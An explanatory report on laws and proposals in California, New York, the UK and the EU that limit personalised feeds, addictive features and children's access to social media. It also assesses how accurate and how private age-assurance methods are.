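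California's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*, usually called SB 976, bars companies from providing an "addictive feed" to a minor without a parent's verifiable consent. The ban currently applies only when a company actually knows that the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, a company will have to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before providing such a feed without that consent. The technology industry challenged the law in court before it took effect.

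Despite the name, nobody has to show that a particular feed is addictive. The act defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks posts by users on the basis of information the user provided, or other information associated with the user or their device. It then makes exceptions. Without consent, a service may still:

- show posts by an account the child has asked to see, if it doesn't use other personal information to select them and videos don't play automatically
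- answer a search, if it does not keep the search terms linked to the child
- follow the child's request to block a particular post or creator, or to show more or less of them
- use privacy and accessibility settings, and signals about whether the user is a minor
- deliver private messages.

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act uses a similar definition and similar exceptions. It also lets a service show posts from a page or group that the child has joined. Under draft rules that the state's attorney general published in September 2025, a feed without consent would show posts from accounts the child follows or has otherwise selected, in a set order such as by date. A company would need the minor's agreement before asking a parent, and either could later withdraw consent. The act allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

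Both laws also bar a company from withholding the service, making it worse or charging more for it because a family's refusal means the company can't provide a personalised feed.

If no parent consents, only the friend's post, of the three items, is certain to appear in the invented child's feed. The diet video and the football lesson disappear because the child doesn't follow the accounts that posted them. The child did ask for football, but California's exceptions cover particular posts and creators, and a saved interest in a topic doesn't clearly fit any of them. The child could get the lesson back by searching for it or following the coach who posted it.

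If a parent consents, these laws allow the original order, with the diet video first. The parent therefore chooses between a feed with no personal recommendations and one that may rank on any data the service holds about the child. A parent who would allow football recommendations but not ranking by watch time may find no setting for that, because neither law requires the company to offer one.

This dependence on parents is the main weakness of consent. A parent can't see the ranking weights, and a busy one may agree just to end an argument. The children with the least supervision at home may be the most likely to get the full feed. Others will miss useful recommendations because a parent never answers the request, or because a teenager doesn't want to discuss the account with a parent. Still, parents know their own child far better than a legislature does, and some 17-year-olds can manage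 a personalised feed well.

The exceptions also don't protect children from harmful posts by accounts they follow. If a child follows an account that promotes self-harm, the law allows its posts to appear in the feed without a parent's consent. Under Ofcom's codes, the service should leave them out.

### Banning the personalised feed

A later California law removes the parent's choice for users under 16. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1709* (2026) on 10 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 976's consent rule will then matter mainly to 16- and 17-year-olds.

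The bill began as a ban on accounts. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, worked with youth safety advocates to persuade legislators to regulate the design of the services instead. The final law, which no legislator in either house voted against, bars covered platforms from providing addictive features, including personalised feeds and autoplay, to users under 16. Platforms can still offer these users accounts without those features, according to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the law.

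The bill's definitions build on SB 976. A California Assembly committee found that an early version described the platforms it covered in language "virtually identical" to that law's. The version before the Legislature in spring 2026 applied the term "addictive feature" to anything "psychologically exploitative" that a company designs to hold users' attention and that could be expected to make them use the service compulsively. Its examples were notifications, addictive feeds, endless scrolling, autoplay and any feature that learns from a user's behaviour in order to prolong engagement. It also listed exceptions for feeds. Legislators amended the bill again before passing it.

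A definition of that kind leaves room to argue about intent. A company could say that its feed isn't exploitative because it is personalised to help children find football lessons. The state could answer that it doesn't have to prove each feed is exploitative, because the law specifically names addictive feeds. The state's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a ban that required proof of intent for every feed would be slow and expensive to enforce.

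Companies that break the California law face penalties of up to $50,000 for each child, and only the state can enforce it (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). The law also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission within the state's Department of Justice.

Google, Meta and TikTok have filed separate lawsuits to block the law, arguing that it violates their right to free speech, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026). The companies hope to block it before it takes effect, according to KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates*.

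If the signed law has the same exceptions as SB 976, the feed of the child in our example would include the friend's post. It would include the other two items only if the service chose them without using information about the child. This would be the same result as under SB 976 without parental consent, except that a parent could not restore the old order before the child turns 16.

Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, argues that California's law goes further than Australian or EU rules. Australia was consulting on a requirement to prompt users to switch ranking off, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Both rely on people using the option. This is a fair comparison of the rules' strength, but the EU's option is available to adults as well as children, in 27 countries.

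Limiting what a child's feed can be ranked on also removes useful personalisation. A service might no longer be able to recommend captioned videos to a deaf 14-year-old based on what they had watched before, although SB 976's exception for accessibility settings would allow it to use a captions setting. A child in a remote area with an unusual hobby would have to search for others who share it, and would need to know what to search for. Children who already have many friends on a service and know which creators they like will lose less than newcomers, whose feeds will start almost empty.

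The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a more fundamental objection before the final vote. In the Deeplinks post *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026), it argued that the amended bill was still a ban on social media for under-16s and threatened the free speech and privacy of all Californians. The privacy argument has some force, because a platform can't treat under-16s differently without finding out which users are under 16. Calling the law a ban on social media seems too strong for a service such as Instagram, where a feed of friends' posts is still worth having. It's closer to the truth for TikTok, which people use mainly to watch strangers' videos.

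SB 976 may also do less for safety than its supporters expect. Its definition concerns information about the user, so a service could apparently rank videos by how long everyone else watches them and show every 13-year-old the same list. If other people also watch the diet video for 30 seconds and the football lesson for 12 seconds, the list would put the diet video first again. This non-personalised feed would be worse for the child than one that took account of an interest in football.

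### Likes, follows and searches

The approaches differ most on signals that are neither clearly explicit nor clearly implicit. The table shows how three of the texts treat each signal. SB 976's restrictions apply when no parent has consented.

| Signal | Ofcom's codes | EU guidelines | SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | No restriction | Only after a best-interests assessment | Not allowed |
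| Like | No restriction | Not named | Not allowed |
| Follow | No restriction | Not named | Allowed, to show that account's posts |
| Search | No restriction | Not named | Allowed, if the terms are not kept with the user's data |
| Chosen topic | No restriction | Explicit; has priority | No clear exception |
| "Show me less" | Large services should offer it | Explicit; must have a lasting effect | Allowed for a particular post or creator |

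Likes matter most in practice, because services collect so many of them. A child presses the button on purpose, but may do so only to please a friend, and liking one diet video doesn't mean wanting a hundred more. The EU guidelines include "I don't like this" in the feedback that platforms should take into account, but don't classify likes. KGI groups likes with clicks as signs of engagement. SB 976 doesn't need to classify them, because it restricts the use of any earlier interaction with other people's posts, whether deliberate or not.

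A definition in the KIDS Act could settle whether likes count as explicit signals in Europe. If they did, companies could make likes the main signal in children's feeds and encourage children to like more posts. A better rule would treat a like as a weak preference for that post and let children state stronger preferences separately. Follows are easier to classify because a child who follows an account has asked for its posts, but following a football coach doesn't justify recommending every other account that the coach's followers watch.

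Searches are deliberate too, but they can be private or made in distress. A child who searches for "how to stop eating" wants an answer, but probably doesn't want similar videos recommended for the next month. California's rule suits this case well because the service can answer the search but can't keep the words and use them to shape the feed. For the answer itself, the EU guidelines advise platforms to block search terms well known for leading to harmful content and to direct the child to a helpline or other support.

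### Using data to protect a child

A service has to know or assume that a user is a child before it can apply a filter for children, which is why SB 976 allows signals about whether a user is a minor. Under the EU guidelines, platforms should keep reported content out of children's recommendations until a moderator has checked it, and should favour contacts who are in the child's network or age range.

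Protections that depend on one child's behaviour are harder to write rules for. A service could use watch time to detect that a child has started lingering on posts related to eating disorders, and then show fewer of them. A company could justify this under the EU guidelines by concluding that it is in the child's best interests. Without a parent's consent, it's hard to see which exception in SB 976 would cover it. The KIDS Act would switch off recommendations driven by implicit signals, but it may be unclear whether that includes using those signals to recommend less of something.

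Legislators could let a service use watch time to lower an item's score but never to raise it. If the child in the invented example watched several diet videos to the end, the next one would lose points instead of gaining three. The service would still have to record what the child watched, which would reduce the child's privacy, and regulators would need access to the ranking system to check that watch time never raised a score.

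## Which app features must be off by default for children?

Besides ranking videos, apps can play the next one automatically, send notifications at night and let strangers message a child. Few laws in force require companies to turn such features off for children. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act contain the most detailed European list of features that should be off. Two proposed EU laws would make parts of that list mandatory.

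Britain has firmer rules on contact and location. Under its design code, location sharing should be off by default. Under Ofcom's codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, services with a significant risk of grooming should hide children's locations, block direct messages from accounts a child has not connected with, and leave children out of friend suggestions. In California, AB 1709 will bar autoplay and other addictive features for under-16s from January 2027, unless a court blocks it.

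### Features that keep a session going

Infinite scroll loads the next batch of posts before the child reaches the end of the last one. On older websites, readers had to decide whether to click a button for the next ten results. Infinite scroll removes that decision, so a child who would have stopped at the bottom of a page may keep going.

Autoplay does much the same for video. When one clip ends, the next starts unless the child stops it within a few seconds. Autoplay has good uses, such as playing music or helping a child who finds it hard to tap a screen. According to KGI, the EU guidelines recommend that both features be off by default.

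### Features that bring a child back

Push notifications reach a child's phone even when the app is closed. Some deliver messages from friends, but others are mainly meant to bring the child back to the app, and a company can time these for the hour when the child usually opens it. Regulators worry most about notifications at night because they can disrupt a child's sleep. 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the guidelines call for notifications to be off by default, particularly during core sleep hours. New York's SAFE for Kids Act will bar services from notifying minors about personalised feeds between midnight and 6 am without a parent's consent.

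A streak counts how many days in a row a child has used an app, and resets to zero after a missed day. The longer the streak, the more the child loses by taking a day off, even if the app has become a chore. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak together, so a child who stops also ends it for the friend.

According to Chambers' *EU's Digital Shield*, the guidelines list like counts, streaks and read receipts among the features to turn off by default. Read receipts tell a sender that the child has opened a message. Like counts give every post a public score. In the experiment described in *Getting Fewer "Likes" Than Others on Social Media* (Lee et al., 2020), adolescents who received few likes in a staged exchange felt more rejected than those who received many. The test was brief and does not show lasting harm. California's SB 976 also required platforms to hide like counts from minors by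 default, but a federal appeals court blocked that provision in 2025 on free speech grounds.

### Features that expose a child to strangers

Under the guidelines, minors' accounts are private by default, and other users cannot download what minors post. A public profile would let anyone read a child's posts and copy the photographs. Access to location, the camera and the microphone is also off by default. Location sharing can reveal more than a child realises, including where they live, because their phone is at the same address every night.

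Friend suggestions usually rely on shared contacts, which helps a new pupil find classmates. But an adult who persuades one pupil to accept a request then has a friend in common with much of the class, and the software may start suggesting that adult to the others. If strangers can also send messages, the adult can message the other pupils without being accepted. The guidelines let minors interact only with accounts they have already accepted.

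The case for restricting contact by default rests on the severe harm that unwanted contact can directly cause, so the uncertain research about feeds and mood does not affect it. The case for turning off autoplay and streaks is weaker if doing so doesn't change what children do.

### Do defaults and stopping points change behaviour?

Defaults have large effects in other fields. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found that making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied widely. People often keep a default because they don't care enough to change it, so turning streaks off by default may have less effect on a teenager whose friends all have them.

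In the most relevant experiment on stopping points, *Coco's Videos* (2018), Hiniker and colleagues gave 24 families with preschoolers a video app for three weeks. The children planned what to watch, then used three versions of the app. When the app automatically played more videos after the planned ones, children watched for longer and parents had to step in more often. Locking the screen at the end of the plan did not reduce viewing compared with simply stopping playback.

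In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of turning off autoplay on 76 American Netflix users. Turning it off shortened their sessions and reduced their daily viewing.

A prompt that users can dismiss seems to do much less. TikTok tested a tool that interrupted teenagers after 60 minutes and asked for a passcode to continue. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that Kentucky quoted in a lawsuit and NPR reported in 2024. The evidence is thin: two small experiments and one company's test, none of which covers infinite scroll in teenagers. Still, it suggests that turning off autoplay works better than leaving it on and interrupting the child later.

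### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024, according to Scottish Legal News' *EU investigation concludes TikTok is too addictive*. On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Digital Services Act does not define addictive design. The act does require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, and the Commission thinks TikTok did neither properly.

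The Commission says TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being, including that of minors and vulnerable adults. It argues that the app constantly "rewards" users with new content, which feeds the urge to scroll and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". This may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

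The Commission found that TikTok's existing tools do too little to reduce the risks. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up.

The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service. It suggests disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. "Over time" could mean turning the features off after a child has scrolled for a while, or phasing them out across the whole service. The two readings would lead to very different products.

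Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok rejected the assessment as completely false. PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that the company has the right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could lead to a fine. The investigation was still open in May 2026, and in late September Galissaire still described the finding as preliminary.

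The "autopilot" theory is the part of the case that is easier to dispute, because little research isolates single features. But the Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to examine and reduce a foreseeable risk, and ignoring data on children's use at night would be good evidence of that.

In July 2026 the EU demanded a "youth mode" to protect children from the same four kinds of feature, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026).

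### What counts as addictive design?

As recently as August 2025, "addictive design" had no official legal definition, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). The term has since appeared in two proposals, the KIDS Act of September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

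| | KIDS Act, Article 9 | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Minors | Consumers of any age |
| Services | Social networks and video-sharing platforms | Any business with such features that targets EU consumers |
| Test | Intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive or excessive use |
| Examples | Autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks; notifications that pull minors back; rewards for posting or livestreaming; pressure to return or lose benefits | Autoplay; uninterrupted scrolling; streaks; some interactions with AI |
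| Main duty | Do not design or run the service this way | Let users switch the feature off |

The two tests are more similar than the duties. Under both, a company's lack of intent to cause compulsive use is no defense. "Likely" may cover slightly more than "reasonably foreseen", since a feature can be likely to cause compulsive use before anyone could have foreseen it. The difference would rarely matter for a large platform that measures every session.

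The duties differ much more. According to Galissaire, Article 9 would prohibit these designs for minors, so a 16-year-old presumably could not turn autoplay back on. The KIDS Act has separate duties on safe settings and contact with other users.

Article 17 would give consumers an off switch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the article would cover free apps because the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. The Commission could also update the rules on addictive features without a new law.

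Breaking Article 17 would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cases. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force, according to EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposed law.

Some lawyers think regulators could have acted already under EU consumer law. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that this law prohibits "hyper-engaging dark patterns", interfaces that combine large amounts of data with a human behavioural trait to make people stay longer. That definition is narrower than either proposal because it excludes simple streaks, which only need a record of the days someone used the app.

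ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category of "addictive" features. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

The objection is partly valid for "excessive", since a good novel can also keep a child awake, though a novel can't send reminders late at night as an app can. "Compulsive" is easier to define because researchers already measure compulsive use with questionnaires. Neither proposal requires a diagnosis. Still, a regulator would have trouble deciding which features to restrict from the general words alone, so the lists of features matter.

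### Three hard cases

A child who practises Spanish for five minutes a day is hardly using an app excessively, but the fear of losing a 200-day streak is the kind of pressure that Article 9 describes. The article would probably not apply, because a language-learning app is not normally a social network or a video-sharing platform, and Dreyer notes that the KIDS Act exempts some educational services. The Digital Fairness Act would cover a commercial app if its streak met the test for encouraging compulsive or excessive use. The app would then need an off switch, which seems sensible. A better design would record the days practised and not reset the count after a missed day.

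Autoplay between episodes of a children's series is a harder case. It removes the natural stopping point at the end of an episode. Article 9 would apply on a video-sharing platform such as YouTube, although a company could argue that a pause after every second episode is a "meaningful break". The article probably does not cover a subscription service that chooses its own programmes and has no user uploads. Parents using such a service would have only the Digital Fairness Act's off switch, even for the same cartoon. This gap is odd because the experiment with preschoolers studied almost exactly this use of autoplay.

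The third case is a reminder from a friend. If a friend types "are you coming back on?", that is a private message, and blocking it would interfere with the friendship. An unprompted notification from the app, such as "Your friend misses you! Your streak ends in two hours", uses the friend's name to restart a session. A ready-made button that the app shows the friend just before the streak ends falls between the two. I would treat that as the company's notification, since the company chose the wording and the moment. Messaging apps are outside the KIDS Act, so Article 9 would not cover the same reminder there. A service could avoid most of the problem by delivering friends' messages silently at night.

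### A ban, a default or an off switch

Suppose 1,000 teenagers use an app and only 10% of them ever change a setting. If autoplay is on by default but can be turned off, 100 of them will avoid it. If it is off by default, 900 will. That number falls to 400 if the app repeatedly prompts them to turn autoplay on and 60% eventually agree. A ban would keep autoplay off for all 1,000, including those with a good reason to want it.

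A European Parliament committee has favoured the stricter end of this range for children. It voted 32 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a report calling for a default ban on the most harmful addictive practices for minors, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

The Commission considered a rule for the Digital Fairness Act that would have disabled attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but chose the off switch instead. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected the rule partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. The European Consumer Organisation supports the Commission's proposal as a way to give people back control of their time and money, according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026).

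Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the off switch leaves users with too much work. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to these features, though people who answer consultations are not typical consumers. The comparison with cookie banners is convincing, because companies turned a right to refuse tracking into a series of tiresome pop-ups and could do the same with autoplay.

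Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has likewise blamed "business models that treat our children's attention as a commodity", according to Malay Mail (2026). The Digital Fairness Act would ban some of the obvious tricks, such as repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and making it needlessly complicated to refuse. But those bans would help only people who have already found the setting that turns a feature off.

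Whether children should be able to turn a feature on probably depends on the feature. An off default suits autoplay, because a 17-year-old who wants it for music can turn it on in a few seconds. Streaks are less suited to individual choice, because one child's decision puts pressure on their friends. It is hard to see what a 12-year-old gains from being able to turn on messages from unknown adults.

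California's AB 56, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, takes a weaker approach. From 1 January 2027, social media platforms with addictive feeds must show minors a health warning, but the law doesn't require them to turn any features off. The warning appears for at least 10 seconds when the child first opens the app each day, though the child can dismiss it. After three hours of use, it returns for at least 30 seconds and can't be skipped, and it appears again after each further hour. The warning is that social media may benefit some young users but is associated with significant mental health harms and has not been proven safe.

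The warning's wording fits the evidence fairly well because it claims an association, not a cause. The warning puts little burden on companies and takes nothing away from children who use the apps happily. But the version that cannot be skipped comes late, after a child has spent three hours on the app. By then, the 30-second pause may do more good than the words, because it is the only stopping point the law adds to the feed.

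## How can a service tell that a user is a child?

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. It includes age verification, which relies on a record such as a passport, and age estimation, which infers a likely age from the user's face or behaviour. A phone's operating system or app store can also pass an age range to an app, so the app does not need to do its own check.

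### Asking the user or checking a record

Self-declaration is the simplest method. The user types a date of birth or ticks a box, and the service compares the answer with its age limit. The service relies entirely on the user's answer, which may be false.

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software checks that the document looks genuine, reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with a live selfie. *Age assurance technologies and inclusion considerations*, research published by the British government, found that such documents generally give a high level of confidence in a user's age. They also reveal far more than an age, including the user's name and document number. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Some users had sent the documents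 to appeal against a decision about their age.

Banks and mobile networks already know their customers' ages. In an open banking check, the user logs in to their bank and allows it to confirm that they are over 18. The service needs only a yes or no, though the bank may learn that its customer asked for an age check. A mobile check uses the network's record of whether an adult has removed the adult content filter from the user's number. It fails if a child uses a phone after a parent has removed the filter. A British credit card shows that its holder is an adult, but a debit card doesn't, because children can have one. These checks can separate adults from children, but most can't tell a 13-year-old from a 15-year-old.

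### Estimating age from a face or from behaviour

Face estimation starts with a selfie. Software first checks that a live person is in front of the camera, not a photograph. A model trained on faces of known age then estimates the user's age, which the service compares with its age limit. The provider receives a picture of the user's face but doesn't need a name and can delete the picture immediately. EU law gives biometric data special protection when a company uses it to identify a person, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. Software that only estimates age may fall outside that rule, but users still have to trust the provider to delete the picture.

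A service can also infer age from data it already holds, such as the accounts a user follows or a friend's message wishing them a happy 14th birthday. Meta said in 2025 that it was using AI in this way to find teenagers who had given an adult birth date on Instagram, and was moving them to its settings for teenagers. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company has to profile every account, including those of adults, and has little data on new ones. The software may misclassify a teacher as a pupil, or a child using a parent's tablet as the parent.

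### How accurate is a face scan?

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested six companies' age-estimation software on about 11.5 million photographs from American government files. On visa photographs, the most accurate software was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best in NIST's 2014 test. Error rates were almost always higher for female faces than for male faces, and they also varied with image quality and the person's region of birth.

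Australia tested age-assurance technology before its minimum-age law took effect. In June 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported early results from the government's Age Assurance Technology Trial. Face scans estimated school pupils' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases, but placed some 15-year-olds in their twenties or thirties. Later that year, the trial's final report concluded that age assurance could work privately and effectively, although no single method suited every service. It also found that estimating age from faces was less reliable near an age limit and for some groups, including non-Caucasian users.

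On a service with an age limit of 16, misjudging a 15-year-old's age by a few months can change the result of an age check, while a 40-year-old would pass even if the estimate were off by a few years.

### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are under 16. If its method for identifying children misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it lets 10,000 children through and stops 45,000 older users.

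The method also stops 90,000 children, so a third of the people it stops are old enough to use the service. That share depends heavily on how many users are children. If only 10,000 of the million were under 16, the same method would stop 9,000 children and 49,500 older users, so about 85% of the people it stopped would be old enough.

A simple model can turn the NIST average and the Australian figure into rough estimates of these two error rates, which neither source gives directly. The model assumes that the errors form a bell curve centred on the user's true age. It also assumes that the 100,000 children are spread evenly over the ages of 13, 14 and 15, that each year of age from 16 to 24 has the same number of users, and that the other 600,000 users are 25 or older. The table shows the results for an age limit of 16, treating each person as halfway through their year of age.

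| True age | Wrong side of the limit, using NIST's 3.1-year average error | Wrong side of the limit, using the Australian figure |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26% | 1% |
| 14 | 35% | 8% |
| 15 | 45% | 32% |
| 16 | 45% | 32% |
| 17 | 35% | 8% |
| 18 | 26% | 1% |
| Children let through | about 35,000 | about 13,000 |
| Older users stopped | about 51,000 | about 13,000 |

The first column is probably too pessimistic, because NIST's average covers all ages and software tends to misjudge older adults by more years than it does teenagers. The second is probably too optimistic, because it assumes a bell curve so narrow that software would almost never mistake a 15-year-old for someone of 25, and the Australian software did. Even on the second column's figures, about a third of 15-year-olds would pass as 16.

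A service can let fewer children through by adding a buffer, so that a user has to look at least 18 to pass a limit of 16. With the Australian figure, the model lets about 300 children through but stops about 67,000 users aged 16 or over, including more than nine in ten of the 16-year-olds. Those users would need a second check, usually of a document, and many 16-year-olds have no passport or driving licence. A buffer is therefore much more useful for separating adults from children than 16-year-olds from 15-year-olds.

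### The EU age verification app

A digital credential can prove that someone is over 15 or over 18 without giving their date of birth. The European Union has developed a free, open-source app for this purpose. A check has three steps:

1. The user proves their age once to an approved provider. SCL's *European Commission sets out approach for age verification* lists electronic IDs, passports and identity cards among the accepted proofs.
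2. The provider sends the phone a set of digitally signed credentials, each of which states only that the holder is over 18.
3. When a website asks for proof, the app sends it one credential. The website checks the signature without contacting the provider.

The website receives confirmation that the user is over 18, but not their name or date of birth. The provider knows the user's name but not which websites they visit. If the app uses each credential only once, comparing credentials from two websites won't reveal that they have the same visitor.

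A website and a provider that secretly compared records could still match a credential to the person who received it. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this, because the phone would prove mathematically that it held a valid credential without showing the credential. The app therefore protects users against such collusion only if it uses these proofs.

The credential doesn't show who is holding the phone, so a child who can unlock a parent's phone may be able to use the parent's proof of age. The first version of the credential is for adult content, but adding other age limits would be technically possible, according to Better Internet for Kids. A 15-year-old could get an "over 15" credential only with a document or electronic ID.

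Commission president Ursula von der Leyen declared the app "technically ready" on 15 April 2026 and said that platforms had "no more excuses". Security researchers found vulnerabilities within hours, according to King &amp; Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026). The Commission has urged member states to make age verification available by 31 December 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission’s Approach to Age Verification*. In late November the app was still unfinished, according to German journalist Meineck's *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (2026).

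### "Highly effective" age assurance in Britain

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, services that allow pornography or certain other seriously harmful content must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. To qualify, a method has to be technically accurate in tests, robust in real conditions, reliable from one check to the next, and fair to different groups of people.

Lewis Silkin's *Age assurance in 2026* (2026) summarises a statement by the British regulators on which age assurance methods can meet the standard. These include open banking, matching a photo ID to its holder, face estimation, mobile network checks and digital identity wallets, but not self-declaration, debit cards or a clause in the terms of service.

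Ofcom has not set a numerical pass mark for age checks. This allows the standard to keep up with the technology, and a single percentage could mislead, since software that is 99% accurate for people over 25 may be inaccurate for 16-year-olds. But without a pass mark, a company can't tell in advance whether failing to identify 10% of children is acceptable. Requiring error rates to be published for each year of age near the limit would make methods easier to compare without setting one pass mark for every service.

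### The Commission's case against Meta

*Protection of Minors* (2025), by the think tank CERRE, notes that EU law has no general requirement to check ages. The Commission's guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act recommend age verification for high-risk services such as pornography, and age estimation for medium-risk ones. DSA Observatory's *The Commission’s approach to age assurance* argues that the guidelines overstate how proportionate both methods are and neglect data protection.

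On 29 April 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Instagram and Facebook had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to keep out children under 13, the minimum age in Meta's own terms. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a younger child could enter a false birth date and meet no effective check. Reaching the form to report an underage user took up to seven clicks, and the service did not fill in the user's details. Even after a report, the child could often keep using the service.

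The Commission also called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and said it contradicted evidence that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use one or both services. That figure suggests that asking users to type in their birthday isn't working, though it doesn't give Meta's error rate because it leaves out children who tried to join and failed.

Meta can reply and change its services before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine. The reporting part of the case is the simplest, because a company can shorten a form and investigate the reports it receives without advanced technology such as face scanning.

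### What the KIDS Act would require

The proposed KIDS Act, whose Chapter V deals with age assurance, would set stricter rules. Meineck (2026), in *EU-Kommission will Netz mit Alterskontrollen zupflastern*, analysed a draft that leaked the day before the Commission adopted the proposal. The draft has two levels of age check. Anyone opening an account on a risky social network or video-sharing platform, including adults, would have to go through age verification with the EU app or a similar tool. The definition of "risky" is broad, and a personalised feed or contact with strangers is enough to meet it.

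The second level concerns access without an account. All the services the act covers, including games and chatbots, could stay open to everyone in a version suitable for children. To offer anything else, they would need some form of age assurance, such as a face scan.

Companies would have six months to establish whether existing account holders were under 15, and would then have to deactivate accounts if they could not establish the holder's age. Dreyer explains that a company could skip the check if it was highly certain the holder was over 15, for example because of a stored credit card or the date the account was opened. An account from 2009 is unlikely to belong to a 14-year-old. This exemption could spare many adults a check, but it would also reward companies for having kept old data about them.

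Parents who set up an account for a 13- or 14-year-old would have to prove digitally that they have custody. No such proof currently exists, according to Meineck's account of the data protection authority's opinion.

### Objections on privacy, security and exclusion

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schmon (2026) objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the proposed law would put online services behind age gates, expand intrusive checks and undermine all users' privacy. The Commission's main answer is the app, which is designed to reveal only a user's age. That answer works well for people who use the app, but less well for those whose only option is to send a picture of their face or passport to a private company.

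Industry stresses the security risk. Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, told Reuters that collecting ages, identity documents and data linking children to their parents would create "an attractive target for cybercriminals" (LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). CCIA's members have commercial reasons to oppose the law, but the Discord breach shows that the risk is real. A credential that the website can check and then discard reduces this risk considerably, but establishing custody would still require someone to record which adult is responsible for which child.

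The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who advises the EU on privacy, supports a common European law to protect children online. But in an opinion of 12 November 2026, he recommended fewer age checks and more safe features for everyone. As Meineck reports, he warned that a check people regularly evade may give only an appearance of safety, and asked legislators to consider whether safer design and tools for parents could work as well. He also wants the duties to begin only when the necessary tools are available across the EU. This condition is hard to argue with, since a company without a private method to offer will use a less private one.

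National data protection authorities have been more open to age checks, as long as companies limit the data they use. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, adopted ten principles for age assurance in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU Data Protection Board adopts age assurance statement with guiding principles*.

Checks can also exclude people. An adult may have no passport or smartphone, and face estimation may fail more often for some groups than for others. The British government research recommends offering several methods, and suggests that combining them may be the best way to include more children and young people. In the invented example, if the service offered a document check to the 45,000 older users it wrongly stopped, and 10% of them had no document, it would shut out 4,500 people instead of 45,000. But when a service offers several methods, children will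 look for the one that is easiest to fool.

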